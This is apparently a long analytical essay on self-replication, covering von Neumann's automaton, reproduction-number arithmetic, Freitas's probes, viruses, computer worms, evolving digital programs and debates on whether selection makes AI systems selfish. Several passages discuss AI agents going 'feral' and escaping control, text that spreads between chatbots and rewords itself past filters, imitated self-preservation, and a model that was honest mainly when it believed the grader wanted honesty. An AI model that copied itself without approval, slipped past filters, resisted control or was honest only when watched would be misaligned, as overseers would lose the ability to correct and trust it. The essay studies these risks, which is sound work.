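In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine must contain to build another machine like itself, and a goal is not one of the parts. An internal state that made an agent resist shutdown would be good evidence that the agent had a goal of its own, but a machine can copy itself without such a state.

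### Von Neumann's automaton

The machine has four parts:

- The constructor takes a coded description of any machine and builds that machine from the materials around it.
- The copier takes a description and duplicates it without acting on it.
- The controller runs the constructor and then the copier, attaches the duplicate description to the new machine and sets the new machine going.
- The description contains coded instructions for building the constructor, the copier and the controller.

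The description does not include itself, because it would then also have to include its description of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by having the machine use one description in two ways. The constructor executes it as instructions to build the new machine. The copier duplicates it as a string of symbols, without interpreting them, and the new machine needs this copy to reproduce in turn.

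Living cells also use DNA in both ways. They follow its instructions to make proteins, and they copy it when they divide. Von Neumann worked out this logic before Watson and Crick determined the structure of DNA in 1953.

Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, gives the dimensions of von Neumann's simplest example of a self-replicating machine, which occupies a flat grid of squares. Its body is a box of 80 by 400 squares, and its description is a tail 150,000 squares long. The box organises the inert squares around it into a second box, then copies its tail and attaches the copy. In another version, the machine assembles its offspring from a stockroom of finished components. Freitas defends this version by arguing that people also need a well-stocked environment of air, water and food to reproduce.

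The reply is fair, and it helps explain why software copies itself so easily. A replicator can contain less when its surroundings supply more. An ordinary computer already copies and runs files, so a self-copying program needs little more than its own text and a few commands. For the same reason, an OpenClaw-like agent can consist of only 50 kilobytes of files, as long as it can rent a server and call a company's model.

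Of the four parts, the description comes closest to being a goal, because it specifies something that doesn't exist yet and guides the machine in building it, as a knitting pattern guides a knitter. But to have a goal, the machine would need to keep working towards the result when circumstances changed, and von Neumann's automaton can't do this. Its controller follows a fixed sequence, so if something already occupies the squares it needs, it doesn't look for room elsewhere.

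### The reproduction number

A machine that can copy itself won't necessarily spread. That depends on its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new working copies each copy produces before something removes it:

R = a × p

Here a is the average number of times a copy tries to replicate, and p is the chance that a try produces a working copy. If there are N₀ copies at the start, the next generation has N₀ × R and the one after that has N₀ × R × R. After t generations, the newest generation has

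N = N₀ × R^t

Suppose 100 copies each make four attempts. The outcome depends heavily on whether an attempt succeeds 30% or 20% of the time:

| Generation | 4 attempts at 0.3 (R = 1.2) | 4 attempts at 0.2 (R = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 80 |
| 5 | 249 | 33 |
| 10 | 619 | 11 |

After ten generations, one population has grown about sixfold and the other has shrunk to about a tenth of its original size. Defenders can therefore end the growth without stopping every copy. With R at 1.2, they need to block just over one in six of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Growth can also end without defenders. If copies have taken a sixth of the suitable hosts, and attempts on those hosts fail, R falls to 1.

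The formula gives averages, but luck matters a lot when there are few copies. If a copy makes four independent attempts to replicate, each with a 0.3 chance of success, it has a 24% chance of producing no new copies. Its line has about a 60% chance of eventually dying out, even though R is above 1. If ten copies start out together, the chance that all their lines die out is below 1%. The disappearance of one escaped copy of a program is therefore only weak evidence that the program can't spread.

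Agency can affect spread by changing a or p. Suppose the failing replicator with p = 0.2 could recognise each failure and try once more by a different route, again with a 20% chance of success. Its chance of success per attempt would rise to 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, and R would rise from 0.8 to 1.44. But a mindless replicator that made eight attempts instead of four would have an R of 1.6. Flexible pursuit of a goal helps most when each attempt takes a lot of resources, or when the same obstacle would block every repetition of the same method.

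### A spacecraft that builds its successor

A spacecraft that had to build its successor from rock and gas would get much less help from its surroundings than a computer program does. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) credit Michael Arbib with first proposing self-replicating probes in the scientific literature, in 1974. Freitas worked out a design in 1980. That year, a NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), considered a self-replicating factory on the Moon.

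Freitas based his probe on Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for an uncrewed craft that would fly past Barnard's star, about six light-years away. To copy itself, the probe has to stop when it arrives, and the extra fuel and equipment bring its launch mass to about 10.7 million tonnes, nearly 200 times that of Daedalus. It would accelerate for four years to 12% of the speed of light, coast for 43 years and brake for about four more.

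The probe would then land a 443-tonne "seed" on a small moon of a giant planet. For 500 years, the seed would make more machinery like itself, growing by about 1.3% a year into a factory of 346,000 tonnes. The factory would take another 500 years to build one new probe, while balloon-borne industrial plants in the planet's atmosphere collected ten million tonnes of fusion fuel. The seed would build the factory first because it would need 390,000 years to build a probe alone.

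The basic design makes exactly one successor, so R can't exceed 1 and a single failure ends the line. Freitas also considered a factory that lasted 5,000 years and launched nine probes. Even two successes per probe would be enough for enormous growth, since

2³⁷ ≈ 137 billion

One probe could therefore have more than 100 billion descendants in the thirty-seventh generation, roughly one for every star in the Milky Way on a low estimate. If each factory built its two probes one after the other, 37 generations would take less than 60,000 years. Crossing the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years at 12% of light speed would take more than 800,000 years, so at that scale travel takes much longer than replication, even though flight takes up only about 5% of the basic cycle within each generation.

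The doubling would stop much earlier. Probes that travelled six light-years at a time would be at most about 220 light-years from home after 37 generations. That region has perhaps 200,000 stars, so most new probes would find every star within reach already taken. Freitas estimates that exploring the whole Galaxy would take about ten million years. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, found that replicating probes beat single-use ones for searches of more than 1,000 stars at distances beyond 100 light-years.

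The physicist Frank Tipler used similar reasoning in *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* (1980). He argued that any civilisation capable of interstellar travel would eventually build self-replicating probes, which could explore the Galaxy in less than 300 million years. The Galaxy is more than ten billion years old and we see no probes, so he concluded that no such civilisation has existed in it.

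Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983) that probes which kept multiplying would eventually consume much of the Galaxy's matter, so a prudent civilisation would not build them and would destroy any it found. Their argument holds only if nearly every civilisation is prudent or the policing is very good, because one careless launch could start the spread. Tipler's argument requires R to stay above 1 for thousands of generations of machines that nobody has built. The absence of probes is consistent with an empty Galaxy, one whose civilisations are cautious, or one in which the probes break down.

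Neither argument requires the probes to want anything, and a single probe would do very little damage. Freitas estimated that a moon 100 kilometres across might contain enough molybdenum, a metal the design uses heavily, for about 100,000 probes. If the probes all stayed there, they would use it up within 17 doublings.

### How much the probe has to decide

In Freitas's design, the probe's computers have to choose a suitable moon from a distance, find ore, schedule production and repairs, and deal with unforeseen emergencies. They are at least ten times as complicated as the Daedalus computers, which already had to vary the operational goals in their own software. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree, and on their account such a probe would have far more of it than von Neumann's automaton.

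The probe needs this much agency partly because moons are less predictable than a grid of identical squares, and partly because it makes so few copies. A fungus that releases a million spores reaches an R of 1.2 if each spore has a 1.2-in-a-million chance of success. A probe with two attempts needs a 60% chance on each to reach the same R, so it can't leave much to luck. Software is more like the fungus because it is easy to copy, although an AI agent could combine easy copying with good judgement.

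Designers can also reduce the decision-making a probe has to do by having it make fewer of its own parts. Engineers have proposed small probes that would carry a supply of microchips and copy only their simpler parts, so they could replicate only until the chips ran out. An AI agent that depends on a company's model has a similar weakness.

Accounts of agency differ on whether the designers' goals would count as the probe's own. Butlin would probably say that the probe could be an agent but would have no desires, because its designers specified its goals. Barandiaran and Almendros might see a stronger case for agency in the probe than in a chatbot, since the factory makes and repairs its own parts and would stop working if it didn't.

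It also matters whether the goal now lies with the designers or the probes. In an exchange with readers, Boudry argues that any objective people give an AI system should remain conditional, holding only until an authorised person cancels it. The probe's objective would be hard to cancel. A message to Barnard's star takes six years, and after a thousand generations there may be nobody left to send one. The designers may have wanted to learn about distant planets, but the probes would inherit only the instructions in their memory. They could go on building copies long after anyone had stopped wanting the results.

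### Natural selection and copying errors

Over many generations, the instructions might change. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, cites three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin stated in 1970. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect survival and reproduction, and offspring must tend to inherit them. The conditions apply to anything that copies itself, even if it is not alive and has no goals.

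Von Neumann's automaton could meet these conditions. If an error changes its description, the offspring both follows the changed version and passes it on. Damage to the machine's body isn't inherited in this way, because the constructor works from the description.

A small advantage can spread quickly once the conditions hold. Suppose 99 programs follow an instruction to stop after making one copy, which gives them an R of 1, and one faulty program doesn't follow it and has an R of 1.2. After 30 generations, there are still 99 programs that follow the instruction and, on average, about 237 that don't. The faulty program doesn't have to represent stopping as bad for this to happen.

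Copying errors supply the variation, but too many of them destroy what selection has built up. If a description has L symbols and each has a chance u of being wrong in the copy, the chance of a flawless copy is

Q = (1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

The number of flawless copies changes by a factor of R × Q each generation, where R is the average number of copies each replicator leaves and Q is the chance that a copy has no errors. This ignores the rare errors that undo earlier ones. With R = 1.2 and a description of 1,000 symbols, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 gives R × Q ≈ 1.09, so the original design continues to spread. At 1 in 1,000, R × Q is about 0.44 and the original disappears, though altered copies may survive if they still work. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out a general limit of this kind, which implies that longer descriptions need more accurate copying. Boudry and Friederich report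 that DNA copying starts with about one error per 100,000 letters, and that proofreading and repair reduce the rate in complex cells to one in ten billion or less per generation.

Freitas's probe would need similar protection. Its full description takes about nine trillion bits, or 1.1 terabytes, close to the size of the 500-billion-weight model described earlier. The probe carries six copies and settles disagreements by majority vote. If damage flipped one bit in a million at random (an invented figure), a single copy would contain about nine million errors, but a majority vote among three copies would leave about 27.

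Accurate copying also slows evolution down. Freitas estimates that significant evolution in probes would take about a million generations, or a billion years. That is a hundred times longer than they would need to explore the Galaxy. If pairs of probes compared and recombined their designs, as organisms do in sexual reproduction, significant evolution might take only 1,000 to 10,000 generations. With no errors and no other source of change, evolution stops, which is why Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection.

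Computers copy model weights almost perfectly, so variation among AI systems has to come mainly from developers retraining models, users editing agents' instructions, and some agents rewriting their own notes. These changes can be much larger than a mutation, and people or models often make them for a reason. Companies also borrow ideas from one another, so traits can pass between separate lineages. These differences make biological evolution an uncertain guide to how fast AI systems would evolve, or in what direction.

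### Would selection make AI systems selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions. There are many of them, some are more successful than others, and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones. Competition pushes companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents and hand over more decisions to them. Hendrycks expects those agents to be "deceptive" and "power-seeking" and to "follow weak moral constraints", because agents with these traits will often outcompete others.

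In nature, altruism can evolve when it helps relatives or when others return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either kind of altruism would protect us from AI systems that surpassed us in every respect, since they would not be our relatives and would gain little from our help. Digital generations can also be very short, so harmful traits might spread before anyone reacted.

"Selfish" has a broad meaning in this argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates it, uses the word for any trait that expands AI systems' influence at people's expense. An AI system that helped to build more intelligent but less understandable successors would count as selfish, even if it was only performing its assigned task. Boudry and Friederich reserve the word for a system that has its own continued existence as an unconditional goal, whatever its designers want. Competition could therefore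 produce many AI systems that are selfish in the broad sense without making any of them selfish in the narrow sense.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this would make AI systems selfish. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet many breeds have become gentle and obedient because breeders often killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from reproducing. The expectation of selfishness comes from blind selection in the wild, where no one chooses which animals reproduce. Developers still decide which AI systems to copy and release, so Boudry and Friederich call those systems domesticated. If the systems began to reproduce without supervision, they would have "gone feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be gravely dangerous.

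They acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. But they argue that commercial competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, and flying has become much safer. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has more uses and its makers understand it less well.

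Hendrycks seems right that selection can produce traits nobody asked for, but he doesn't show that the market selects for self-preservation. The domestication argument also has a gap, because breeders select only what they can observe. Boudry and Friederich reply that the worry about AI systems hiding their motives presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain. However, training can produce a misleading trait without any selfishness at the start. Selecting for honesty in tests could favour a model like the late version of o3, which was mostly honest only when it believed the grader wanted honesty.

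Müller, Steels and Szathmáry renewed the dispute in an April 2026 paper on "evolvable AI". They distinguish "breeder" settings, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises without human control. They think people may lose control of AI reproduction even in breeder settings. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains, farmers bred animals and plants for traits that didn't affect people's control over their reproduction. Developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which may erode that control.

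In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming any harder to control. This is a good counterexample to the idea that intelligence always brings a drive to dominate. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard, while a coding agent can work with the kinds of systems that people use to restrict it. Such an agent could become harder to control just by getting better at working around obstacles, even if it didn't want to escape.

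They also disagree about what counts as breeding. Müller and colleagues point out that thousands of people copy and modify openly available models, and that online platforms may favour versions that hold users' attention or get past filters. Boudry compares this to medieval crops, which were shaped by many farmers with different preferences, and says that the resulting harm would still come from human intentions. This seems too simple, because Darwin described an intermediate case, "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like without planning to change the breed. Users who prefer a flattering chatbot may likewise encourage companies to produce more flattery, though neither group set out to breed it.

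The line is hard to draw for the Darwin Gödel Machine, an existing system that keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think such systems are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring. He is right that people control reproduction there, but the system automates variation and heredity, so human control rests mainly on choosing the tests and containing the agents.

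In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues add that developers can judge complex AI systems only by outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry responds that dog breeders also knew nothing about genes. But a dangerous dog can bite only the people near it, while developers may run the same model millions of times. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, developers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

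Boudry also argues that language models can't deceive in the biological sense, because a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. A moth's misleading wing pattern, by contrast, helps the genes behind it spread. AI development does have at least a weak version of this feedback, though. If a company chooses between several trained versions of a model, it copies the one that looks best in tests onto its servers. This selection happens over few generations and under close human control, so it is much less likely than evolution in the wild to build up an elaborate strategy.

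Both sides agree that feral AI systems would be hard to eradicate, because imperfect control favours the systems that evade it. Suppose a filter cuts the R of an ordinary self-copying program from 1.2 to 0.6 but leaves a rare variant at 1.1. The variant, which had been growing more slowly than the ordinary program, is now the only one that grows. Boudry expects a long arms race, as with computer viruses, and sees a threat to human survival only if one AI system improved too fast for anyone to respond.

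How soon feral systems would become dangerous depends partly on what they start with. One of Boudry's readers notes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they inherit what breeders selected. Even if Boudry is right that new animal-like drives might take millions of generations to evolve, selection can spread an existing trait much faster, as the stop-instruction example shows. Language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about avoiding death, and Boudry tells his readers that imitated self-preservation is a real danger and might produce the same behaviour as the genuine kind. If some feral agents imitated self-preservation and therefore survived more often, selection could make the imitation common within tens of generations. This could happen without the agents wanting to survive, provided they kept copying themselves,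 passed the tendency on and escaped human control for that long.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve. An obvious first threshold would be an R above 1 among copies that no person approved.

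## Replicators without goals: viruses, computer worms and digital organisms

Many replicators have reached an R above 1 without goals. Viruses do so in every epidemic, and computer worms have done so across much of the internet. Programs that nobody wrote have also done so in simulations.

### How a cell copies a virus

A virus relies on its host cell for most of the work of reproducing. An RNA phage, for example, is a virus that infects bacteria. Outside a cell, it is just a strand of RNA, which carries its genes, in a protein coat. Once the strand enters a bacterium, the cell makes the proteins it encodes, much as it does with its own RNA. One of these proteins helps form an enzyme that copies only RNA with a certain marker, which the viral strand has and the cell's own RNA lacks. The cell also makes coat protein, which closes around the new strands. The cell then bursts and releases the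 new viruses.

In von Neumann's terms, a virus is mostly description. It adds one part to the copier, and the cell supplies nearly everything else.

Dennett, in *Kinds of Minds*, quotes Manfred Eigen's account of how a virus replicates, in which the virus must "arrange for" the spread of its information and the enzyme "sees" a password. Dennett calls these words poetic licence but finds them hard to resist, because the molecules respond to the right things in the right order even though "there's nobody home". A description in which the cell does nearly all of the acting predicts the same events just as well.

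The virus behind COVID-19 shows how far this process can go. Its genome has about 30,000 letters, and new particles leave an infected cell roughly ten hours after the first one enters, according to *SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) by the numbers* (Bar-On, Flamholz and colleagues, 2020). Without countermeasures, each infected person infected two to four others. At four new infections per person, with about a week between one infection and the next, a single case could lead to a million in a little over two months.

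The coronavirus also varies enough for selection to act on it. It makes about one copying error per million letters per cycle, so about 97% of its copies are flawless (Q ≈ e^(−0.03)). Influenza has a shorter genome but makes about 30 times as many errors per letter, so only about 66% of its copies are flawless. Bar-On and colleagues note that a millilitre of sputum may contain ten million copies of the coronavirus's RNA. With that many copies, every letter of the genome has probably changed in at least one of them.

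### How selection imitates a plan

In 1950, scientists released the myxoma virus in Australia to control wild rabbits. The virus killed tens if not hundreds of millions of rabbits within a few months, according to *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022). The original strain killed 99.8% of infected rabbits, usually in 10 to 12 days. Within a few years, strains that killed 60 to 95% had largely replaced it.

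Milder strains can spread more because mosquitoes and fleas carry the virus from the skin of one rabbit to another, so a rabbit that stays alive and infectious for longer passes it on more often. This requires no restraint by the virus. As an invented example, suppose a rabbit becomes infectious after seven days and each infectious day leads to 0.3 new infections. A strain that kills on day 11 has four infectious days and an R of 1.2, while one that kills on day 23 has 16 infectious days and an R of 4.8. Even if the milder strain were only half as infectious on any given day, its R would be 2.4, and it would soon outnumber the other.

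Then the rabbits evolved resistance. By the 1990s, Australian strains were causing immune collapse in laboratory rabbits, which had no evolved resistance, and some strains killed faster than the original. Kerr and colleagues interpret this as an arms race, in which the virus adapted to resistant hosts. Boudry is right that viruses often grow milder, and myxoma is the textbook example. But even the milder strains killed most of the rabbits they infected, and the trend later reversed.

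The people who released the virus did have goals. The Australian scientists wanted fewer rabbits, and in 1952 a French landowner deliberately infected two wild ones. The virus then spread through wild and farmed rabbits across Europe. Its later evolution depended on which strains spread best, regardless of what those people had wanted.

### Is a virus an agent?

Some viruses adjust their behaviour to their circumstances. Certain phages can either burst the bacterium they infect or lie dormant in its DNA, and *Decoding phage communication* describes what determines which happens. Each infection releases a small signalling molecule, a chain of six amino acids. While the signal is scarce, a viral protein turns on a gene that leads to bursting. As infections accumulate, the signal builds up, enters newly infected cells and changes the protein's shape. The protein then no longer turns on the gene,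 and the phage goes dormant. Dormancy is useful at this point because a strong signal probably means few uninfected bacteria remain nearby.

*The arbitrium system controls prophage induction*, a study of this signalling, calls viruses "sophisticated social agents". Most accounts of agency discussed earlier would not support that description. Dennett would count the phage as an intentional system, though he allows that the agency may be only apparent. List's stricter standard excludes it, because biologists can explain the switch in a few sentences without treating the phage as an agent.

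On a belief-desire account, the signal might count as a very simple representation of how many infections have occurred, but nothing in the phage both represents an outcome and moves the phage to act. No individual phage learns from the results of its actions, as Butlin's test requires, although selection has shaped its ancestors according to the results of their actions. Viruses also don't count as agents on the embodied account, since, as *What is life?* notes, they don't metabolise or grow, and can't reproduce by themselves. The signalling phage might have a little agency, and a flu virus less, but only on a graded account such as Chai and Railton's.

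Other writers attribute agency more readily. *Cellular and Natural Viral Engineering in Cognition-Based Evolution* argues that a phage can't take one path rather than the other without measuring and interpreting information. A lecture from Complexity Explorer places organisms on a "spectrum of adaptive agency" and notes that dependence on a host is a matter of degree, since people also depend on their surroundings for vitamins. An even broader definition would include anything whose behaviour has its immediate cause inside it, such as a beating heart.

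On a thin definition of agency, anything that gets copied because of its own structure has some, so by definition such things can't spread without it. This is a legitimate use of the word, but it makes a self-copying program an agent too, so it gives no reason to think that AI systems can't spread. On a richer definition that excludes viruses, harmful spread doesn't require agency, because viruses spread and do harm without it. The argument that AI systems can't spread because they lack agency therefore works only if it applies the thin definition to viruses and the richer one to AI.

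The thin account is tempting partly because of ordinary language. Scientific American's *The Urgency of Agency* notes that people say organisms do things "in order to survive" when selection has simply removed the ones that did otherwise.

### The Morris worm and SQL Slammer

Computer worms are a simpler case, because anyone can read the whole program and check that it contains no goal. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one onto the internet. Spafford reports in *The Internet Worm Incident* that it spread to thousands of machines and disrupted work and connections for many days.

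According to the security company Radware, Morris said the worm was meant to gauge the size of the network, but it unintentionally disabled around 10% of the network's 60,000 machines. Much of the harm came from repeated copying. The worm checked whether a machine already had a running copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway. Each new copy then tried to spread too, and the load slowed computers to a small fraction of their usual speed.

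The extra copies did not serve Morris's stated purpose of counting machines, since counting each machine once is enough, and they made the network harder to measure. An agent that wanted to count machines would have had a reason to stop making them, but the worm kept copying itself according to its one-in-seven rule.

SQL Slammer, also known as Sapphire, appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked computers running certain Microsoft database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines by their count, and probably considerably more.

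Slammer sent copies of itself to random internet addresses. There were about 4.3 billion possible addresses and 75,000 vulnerable machines, so each attempt had roughly a 1-in-57,000 chance of finding one. For the number of infected machines to double every 8.5 seconds, each copy had to make about 4,700 attempts a second. Like the fungus with its million spores, Slammer spread by making a huge number of attempts, each with a tiny chance of success.

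Random search also explains why the growth slowed. If V machines are vulnerable and N already have the worm, only a fraction 1 − N/V of the hits find a new host:

dN/dt = kN(1 − N/V)

Here k is the early growth rate, ln 2 / 8.5, or about 0.08 per second. With V at 75,000, a single infection would spread to 90% of vulnerable machines in under three minutes according to the equation. The real worm took longer because its own traffic filled parts of the network after about three minutes, leaving many copies too little capacity to search at full speed.

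Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but it overloaded networks and knocked out database servers, which led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. According to a statement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, the analysis found no intent to harm infected machines. Nicholas Weaver, one of the analysts, said in the statement that a slightly larger version could have erased their hard drives. People's choices therefore affected how much harm Slammer did, but it did harm just by copying itself.

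### What stopped the worms

The Morris worm could run on only two kinds of machine, and Spafford (1989) reports in *Crisis and aftermath* that people had found and published several ways to contain it by early the next day. Moore and colleagues conclude in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that Slammer spread too quickly for any human response to be effective. It slowed down when it ran short of new hosts and network capacity. Network operators then blocked its traffic, and administrators restarted and repaired the infected machines. Microsoft had released a fix six months before the outbreak, but many people had not installed it.

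Neither worm could adapt to these measures, because every copy relied on the same few flaws and could not look for another way in. Fixing those flaws on a machine therefore protected it from every copy. The myxoma virus also met hosts that had become harder to infect, but some of its variants could overcome their resistance, and it is still circulating in Australia more than 70 years later.

Ray notes in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that computer viruses and worms can replicate but not evolve, because ordinary machine code is "brittle", meaning that nearly any random change to a program breaks it. This fixed behaviour limits how long a worm can keep spreading once people respond, but it limits the first wave much less. Slammer had reached nearly all of its hosts before adaptation could have helped it.

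### Tierra: parasites that nobody wrote

Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray designed Tierra, a simulated computer with a less brittle machine language, so that programs could evolve on it. The programs could run only inside the simulation. Ray chose this partly for safety, since a self-copying program that evolved on real computers might be hard to eradicate.

Tierra's language has just 32 instructions. Its programs locate code by searching for short patterns instead of using exact addresses, so a small change is less likely to break them. Ray wrote a single 80-instruction "ancestor" that only copied itself, and placed it in a memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. The system occasionally flipped random bits, and once the memory was 80% full, it began removing programs, generally the oldest and most error-prone first. About 375 copies of the ancestor soon filled the available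 space.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions that Tierra executed. The ancestor program marked its copying routine with one pattern and its own end with a similar one, so a single flipped bit could turn the first into the second. A program with this error measured itself as 45 instructions long, copied only that much, and so left its offspring without a copying routine. The offspring could still reproduce because Tierra stopped programs from overwriting each other's memory but not from running the code in it. When the offspring searched for a copying routine, it found and used a neighbour's.

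The short program depended on the ancestor much as a virus depends on a cell. It was faster to copy because it was shorter, so it had an advantage while hosts were common. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach and died off, and the hosts recovered. Ray saw the two populations rise and fall in cycles, as predators and prey do.

Over about a billion executed instructions, 79-instruction programs evolved that resisted the parasites, and then a 51-instruction parasite evolved that overcame their resistance. Other programs captured a parasite's share of processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. In separate runs that favoured small programs, one shrank to 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 steps, compared with the ancestor's 839. The Daily Telegraph (1993) reported that the work had been independently verified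 at Oxford.

No program in Tierra represented any of these strategies. But Ray had supplied a working replicator and a language suited to evolution, so the experiment shows what selection can do with an existing replicator, not where the first one might come from.

### Replicators from random code

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started without a replicator. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programming language was minimal, and only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, or epoch, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and separated the halves. Programs could rewrite themselves and whatever they were joined to, so both halves might change. The system didn't score the programs or reward copying.

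The researchers detected takeovers by measuring how well the soup compressed, since a soup full of copies compresses far better than random bytes. Replicators took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. In one run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first replicator appeared after about 2,350 epochs.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether the soup had contained a replicator from the start. They ran 1,000 fresh soups for only 128 epochs, long enough for an existing replicator to spread, and saw a takeover in three. When they planted a hand-written replicator in each soup, it took over 22% of the time. Most single replicators therefore die out early, often because the program they are joined to overwrites them, but that isn't enough to explain a figure as low as three in 1,000, which suggests that few soups started with a replicator. Random mutation wasn't necessary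 either, since about half of the long runs with no mutation and a fixed schedule of pairings ended in a takeover. They concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

A follow-up from the same Google team has since revised that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a replicator directly, by checking whether it still copies itself after five generations alongside random neighbours. This let them separate a replicator's first appearance from its later spread. They then compared the soup with programs made purely at random:

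| Where the programs came from | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| The interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one other helpful value added to the instructions | 94,000 |

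Interaction is about six times as effective as plain chance at finding replicators, but chance with a better mix of bytes easily beats interaction. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators. That seems fair, although they used their knowledge of the language to choose the best mixes, while the soup's mix improved without help. Interaction is still essential for the takeover, because a replicator can't spread among programs that never interact. When the researchers blocked programs from assembling increasingly long pieces out of copied parts, replicators still appeared but didn't take over.

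The revised explanation of how replicators arise makes it look even easier for them to appear without a goal, though how easy depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, one byte at the start of a program copies itself into its neighbour. About one random program in 256 begins with that byte, so a soup of the usual size would start with around 500 of them, and almost every run had a takeover within 1,000 epochs. In a variant of another language, SUBLEQ, the shortest replicator the researchers could write had 25 bytes. If every byte had to be right, the odds of one arising at random would be one in 256²⁵, or about one in 10⁶⁰, and none appeared in billions of executions. But when the researchers planted one by hand, its copies took over quickly and often, so replicators may spread very well even in an environment where they never arise by themselves.

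Replication can also become tied to usefulness. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), programs that solved a mathematical task got to interact more often, but the system never copied them. Over a million epochs, programs consistently emerged that could both solve tasks and copy themselves. A program that solved the task but couldn't replicate was eventually replaced by one that could.

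### From mindless replicators to AI systems

Slammer is a very clear counterexample to the claim that harmful spread requires agency. It followed a fixed procedure, learned nothing, and disrupted services around the world within minutes. People with goals wrote Slammer and every other worm, and people also released the myxoma virus, but the Morris worm did far more harm than its author said he wanted. The digital soups did no harm, but they show that a replicator can arise without an author.

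These examples don't show that an AI system could spread in the same way. All of these replicators had plenty of hosts that did most of the copying for them: cells that read viral RNA, thousands of servers with the same flaw, or a simulated computer that ran whatever it was given. A large model's weights have far fewer potential hosts because they need powerful hardware.

Prompts and agents' text files exist in conditions closer to those in which mindless replicators have done well, because many language models read text from strangers. Text is also much less brittle than machine code, since a reworded instruction usually still works. A model that passes the text on may reword it, and some of the new versions may get past a filter that stopped the original. The model would then be supplying variation that lets the text adapt in a way Slammer couldn't, even though the text has no goals. Its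 R would depend on how often models act on such text and how quickly people remove it, and measuring those rates requires observing AI systems.

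## Field reports of AI personas and agents that spread

Field evidence on these rates comes mainly from Reddit and Moltbook. On Reddit in 2025, people posted text on behalf of chatbot personas, and other people fed some of it to their own chatbots. On Moltbook, a site that opened in January 2026, AI agents could read and answer one another's posts directly. It is hard to tell how much of the behaviour on either site spread by copying, because people may have directed the posts, or one popular model may have produced the same behaviour repeatedly.

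### Spiral personas

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) investigated what chatbots were doing with users who had developed delusions. She went through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and avoided AI tools in case they sabotaged the work. Most cases did not involve psychosis. More often, people were posting on behalf of AI personas that claimed to be sentient and kept returning to spirals, recursion and mystical symbols, which she called spiral personas.

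Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025, a few cases over the next few months and a sudden rise at the start of April, nearly always involving GPT-4o. She describes a typical case that begins in April, when a user reports that their chatbot has "awakened". In May, the user introduces the persona on Reddit, usually with a long manifesto that the persona wrote, and posts less about their earlier interests. By June, the persona is directing a project, such as a website, a discussion group or a campaign for AI rights. In July, the chatbot writes almost everything the account posts, and users paste messages back and forth so that two personas can converse. Many users stop doing this in August.

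Users passed on two kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a spiral persona in someone else's chatbot. A "spore" is a fuller description of one persona, which lets a user recreate it in a new chat or a different model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half the time they produced a spiral persona. One of her readers had asked a persona to condense itself into a "personality sigil" simply because pasting in whole transcripts used too many tokens. The result was a compact replicator that brought the same persona back in models from several companies, although reasoning models tended to drop it.

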